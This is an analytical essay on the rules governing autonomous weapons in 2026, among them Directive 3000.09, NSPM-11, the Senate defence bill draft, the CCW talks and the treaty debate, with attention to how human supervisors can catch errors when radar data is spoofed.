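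The duty to notify Congress when the senior review is waived is one of the few American rules on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon cannot change by itself. It is a modest rule, because Congress learns of a waiver after the decision, when a unit could already have used the weapon for weeks, and has no power under this section of the law to block it. The duty carries over to any directive that replaces the current one, but if a new directive abolished the senior review, there would be nothing to waive and the notices would stop.

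The same section added legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators could learn more from those reports than from the waiver notices, since most weapons should never need a waiver.

### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. No updated directive was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it.

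The memorandum gives some indication of what the president wanted. According to it, earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A crew that notices a wrong strike and prevents the next one would meet that definition. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", which is central to the 2023 directive, but the new directive could still keep it.

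Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A defence official responded to such worries in a statement to the news outlet NOTUS, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

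The 2023 directive allows weapons that work without a person "in the loop", in the usual sense of someone approving each action, and sets out how officials can clear them for use. A person is in the loop only in the looser sense of always activating the weapon and remaining responsible for it.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have good reason to want them, but reliability does not guarantee human supervision. An air-defence battery may classify 99.9 per cent of tracks correctly and still give its crew no means of recognising that the one it gets wrong is an airliner. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

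Companies can also try to set limits through their contracts, but this safeguard is fragile. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on the uses that AI suppliers must accept. By February, as Tan notes, the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which would not allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to ensure that no supplier could block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

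### The Senate's draft and the final defence bill

The most detailed American proposal came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely accepting the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons while setting conditions for it. The systems it covers would have to:

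- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safes that let people take manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Most public knowledge of supervised weapons comes from a handful of disasters, and a record of near misses could show how often crews catch errors before anyone dies.

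Some of the draft's requirements are hard to apply to existing weapons. Nobody can take manual control of a heat-seeking missile after launch, and operators have no link to a radar-seeking munition in a jammed area. The draft would therefore rule out weapons that the directive allows, unless a commander can supervise by setting limits beforehand. It also repeats the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining how much thought a person must give to a strike, so an operator with a working abort button, full records and 36 seconds per target might comply.

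The draft's clearest rule would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. A ban on machine decisions also would not protect leaders from a machine's false warning. In 1983, people would have made any decision to launch Soviet missiles, but they would have based it on false satellite warnings.

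The House Armed Services Committee's version was much shorter. According to the Arms Control Association, it required the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the detail to the department. The committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

None of the Senate's conditions had become law by early December. The combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was dated 8 December and still needed votes in both chambers. It has sections on the degree of autonomy required of uncrewed ships and on standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones. Regardless of how much of the Senate's language the bill keeps, the American rules in force at that point were the 2023 directive and the waiver law.

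### Too few people to do the checking

Rules on testing and review also depend on having staff to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

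A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

This office does not approve weapons, so the audit does not show that an unsafe weapon was approved. But Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the same plan. It also uses the plan's definition of "robust AI", including in its requirement that weapons be resilient to spoofing.

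The directive also gives a large role to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of new weapons. In May 2025 the secretary of defense ordered that office to cut its workforce and drop any functions the law did not require, according to the GAO. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed reducing its funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would add to the office's duties. If Congress passed the requirements but the office lacked the staff to enforce them, manufacturers' own tests would probably matter more.

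### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers were in wide use. The CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

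On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its text by consensus, including provisions on human judgement and control. In the December 2025 draft, these were measures that states "should" take before and during an attack, such as limiting the scale of an operation and keeping some way to stop the weapon.

This approach focuses more on what happens during an attack than on who approves the weapon years earlier, as the American directive does. It has no equivalent of the directive's three officials and their two rounds of review. But because the text uses the word "should", governments are free not to follow it. A government that shares Türkiye's view that the text sets no new legal standard can support it without changing any of its weapons.

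Despite agreement on a text, the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, ended on 21 November without starting negotiations on a treaty and with a weaker mandate than a treaty's supporters had wanted. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block negotiations even if more than a hundred governments want them.

The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one a year later. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could use one to open treaty negotiations.

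### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty accept that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Their best argument is that this law leaves open the most important question, when a person has to check the target. The ICRC and Sari, for example, disagree about whether the whole check must come before activation. One government could send out a drone to search for nine hours and another could limit the search to 15 minutes, and both could claim to have taken every feasible precaution. A treaty could settle such differences by setting rules on types of target, areas and times.

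National rules are also easy to change. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, waive the review that the directive requires, or decline to say which weapons have been reviewed. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, but each government does its own check and few publish the results. One government could not amend a new treaty on autonomous weapons by itself, and others would have a common standard to cite when they objected to its conduct, although the treaty would not guarantee honest reviews.

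A clear ban can also be easier to follow than a case-by-case judgement. A soldier does not have to weigh military advantage against civilian harm to know that blinding lasers are illegal. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would work the same way.

### The case for relying on existing law

Russia and the United States are among the governments that consider existing law sufficient. Russia has opposed new rules more consistently than the United States, which has detailed rules of its own and has supported voluntary international ones. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Its recommended measures include training people to resist automation bias.

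The strongest argument against a treaty on autonomy is that existing law regulates what a weapon does to people, whatever technology it uses. An attack that targets civilians is a crime whether a drone or a pilot chose the target. A treaty would instead depend on a definition of autonomy, which has been difficult to write. A broad definition covers long-established ship-defence guns, while a narrow one misses software that proposes targets.

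They can also argue that autonomy may save civilians. In a 2018 paper the United States gave examples of weapons that could deactivate themselves or aim more accurately than older ones. If a treaty banned those weapons, armies would go back to relying more on unguided shells.

A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires human approval for each strike. States that obeyed the treaty might therefore be at a disadvantage against states that only pretended to. Recent withdrawals from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines support this worry. In 2025, five European members that border Russia decided to leave the ban because of the threat from Russia.

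The objection about enforcement is weaker for weapons that target people, because investigators can examine captured drones and the pattern of deaths. The objection about definitions also looks weaker after September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a description close to the Pentagon's. Existing law covers the attacks everyone condemns, but it is much less help to a commander who wants to know in advance whether a nine-hour search is allowed. The law's defenders have not agreed on an answer.

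If the consensus rule keeps blocking negotiations, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines. It would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the mine treaty, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not include the countries that matter most. It could still affect them indirectly, for instance if their allies refused to buy or host banned weapons.

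### Space talks do not address autonomy

No current UN negotiation on space security is about how much autonomy a spacecraft or orbital weapon may have. The main forum is a working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which is due to finish in 2028. Its mandate covers weapons in orbit, the use of force against satellites and norms of responsible behaviour. It does not single out autonomy, but delegates could raise the subject under any of those headings.

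A rule on behaviour could still help. For example, governments might agree that no satellite should come within a kilometre of another country's without notice. The rule would apply whether a person or a computer was steering, and other countries could check compliance with telescopes and radar. It would not settle who has to authorise the last 30 metres of an approach, and neither does Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

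The CCW group's description of autonomous weapons is not limited to weapons on Earth, so an interceptor in orbit could fit it. An unarmed inspection satellite does not fit the description, even though it could disable its target by touching it. Neither set of talks therefore addresses the satellite's autonomy, because one deals with autonomy in weapons and the other with conduct in space.

### Which rules would help a supervisor with false data?

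If an enemy feeds false echoes to the battery's radar, the crew could see an incoming missile where there is an airliner. To catch the error, the crew needs information that does not depend on that radar and enough time to use it (see the shared-input argument). This table compares the rules on those two requirements.

| Rule | Who is bound | Does it require an independent source? |
|---|---|---|
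| Law of war on precautions | Parties to a conflict | Not by name, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US Department of Defense | No, though weapons that use AI must resist spoofing |
| Waiver notices | The US secretary of defense | No |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | No |
| Senate draft | Nobody yet | No, but it asks for "adequate" monitoring data |
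| CCW draft of December 2025 | Nobody | No |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | States that have joined the treaty | No |

The oldest rule, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, comes closest to requiring a second check. A crew that has a second radar picture and time to look at it could breach this duty by ignoring it. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. A crew with one screen and 11 seconds has probably done everything feasible, and the rule does not clearly oblige the army to have bought a second radar.

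The Department of Defense directive deals with spoofing more directly than the other American rules. It lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, requires tests against enemy countermeasures, and calls for weapons that use AI to be resilient to false inputs. These provisions aim to prevent the machine from being fooled, but they do not cover what the crew should have available if it is fooled anyway. The required feedback on "system status" would not help much, because a spoofed radar can be working properly.

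Regulators could interpret "adequate monitoring data" in the Senate's draft to include a second source. Otherwise, a manufacturer could comply by showing the crew more figures from the same radar. The draft's record-keeping requirement would let investigators compare the false track with data from elsewhere, but only after the airliner had been destroyed.

Senior officials could demand a second source without a new law. They could decide that a crew with a single radar picture cannot exercise appropriate judgment, and refuse to approve the weapon until the crew has another source. But they can do this only for weapons they review, and the air-defence battery is probably exempt.
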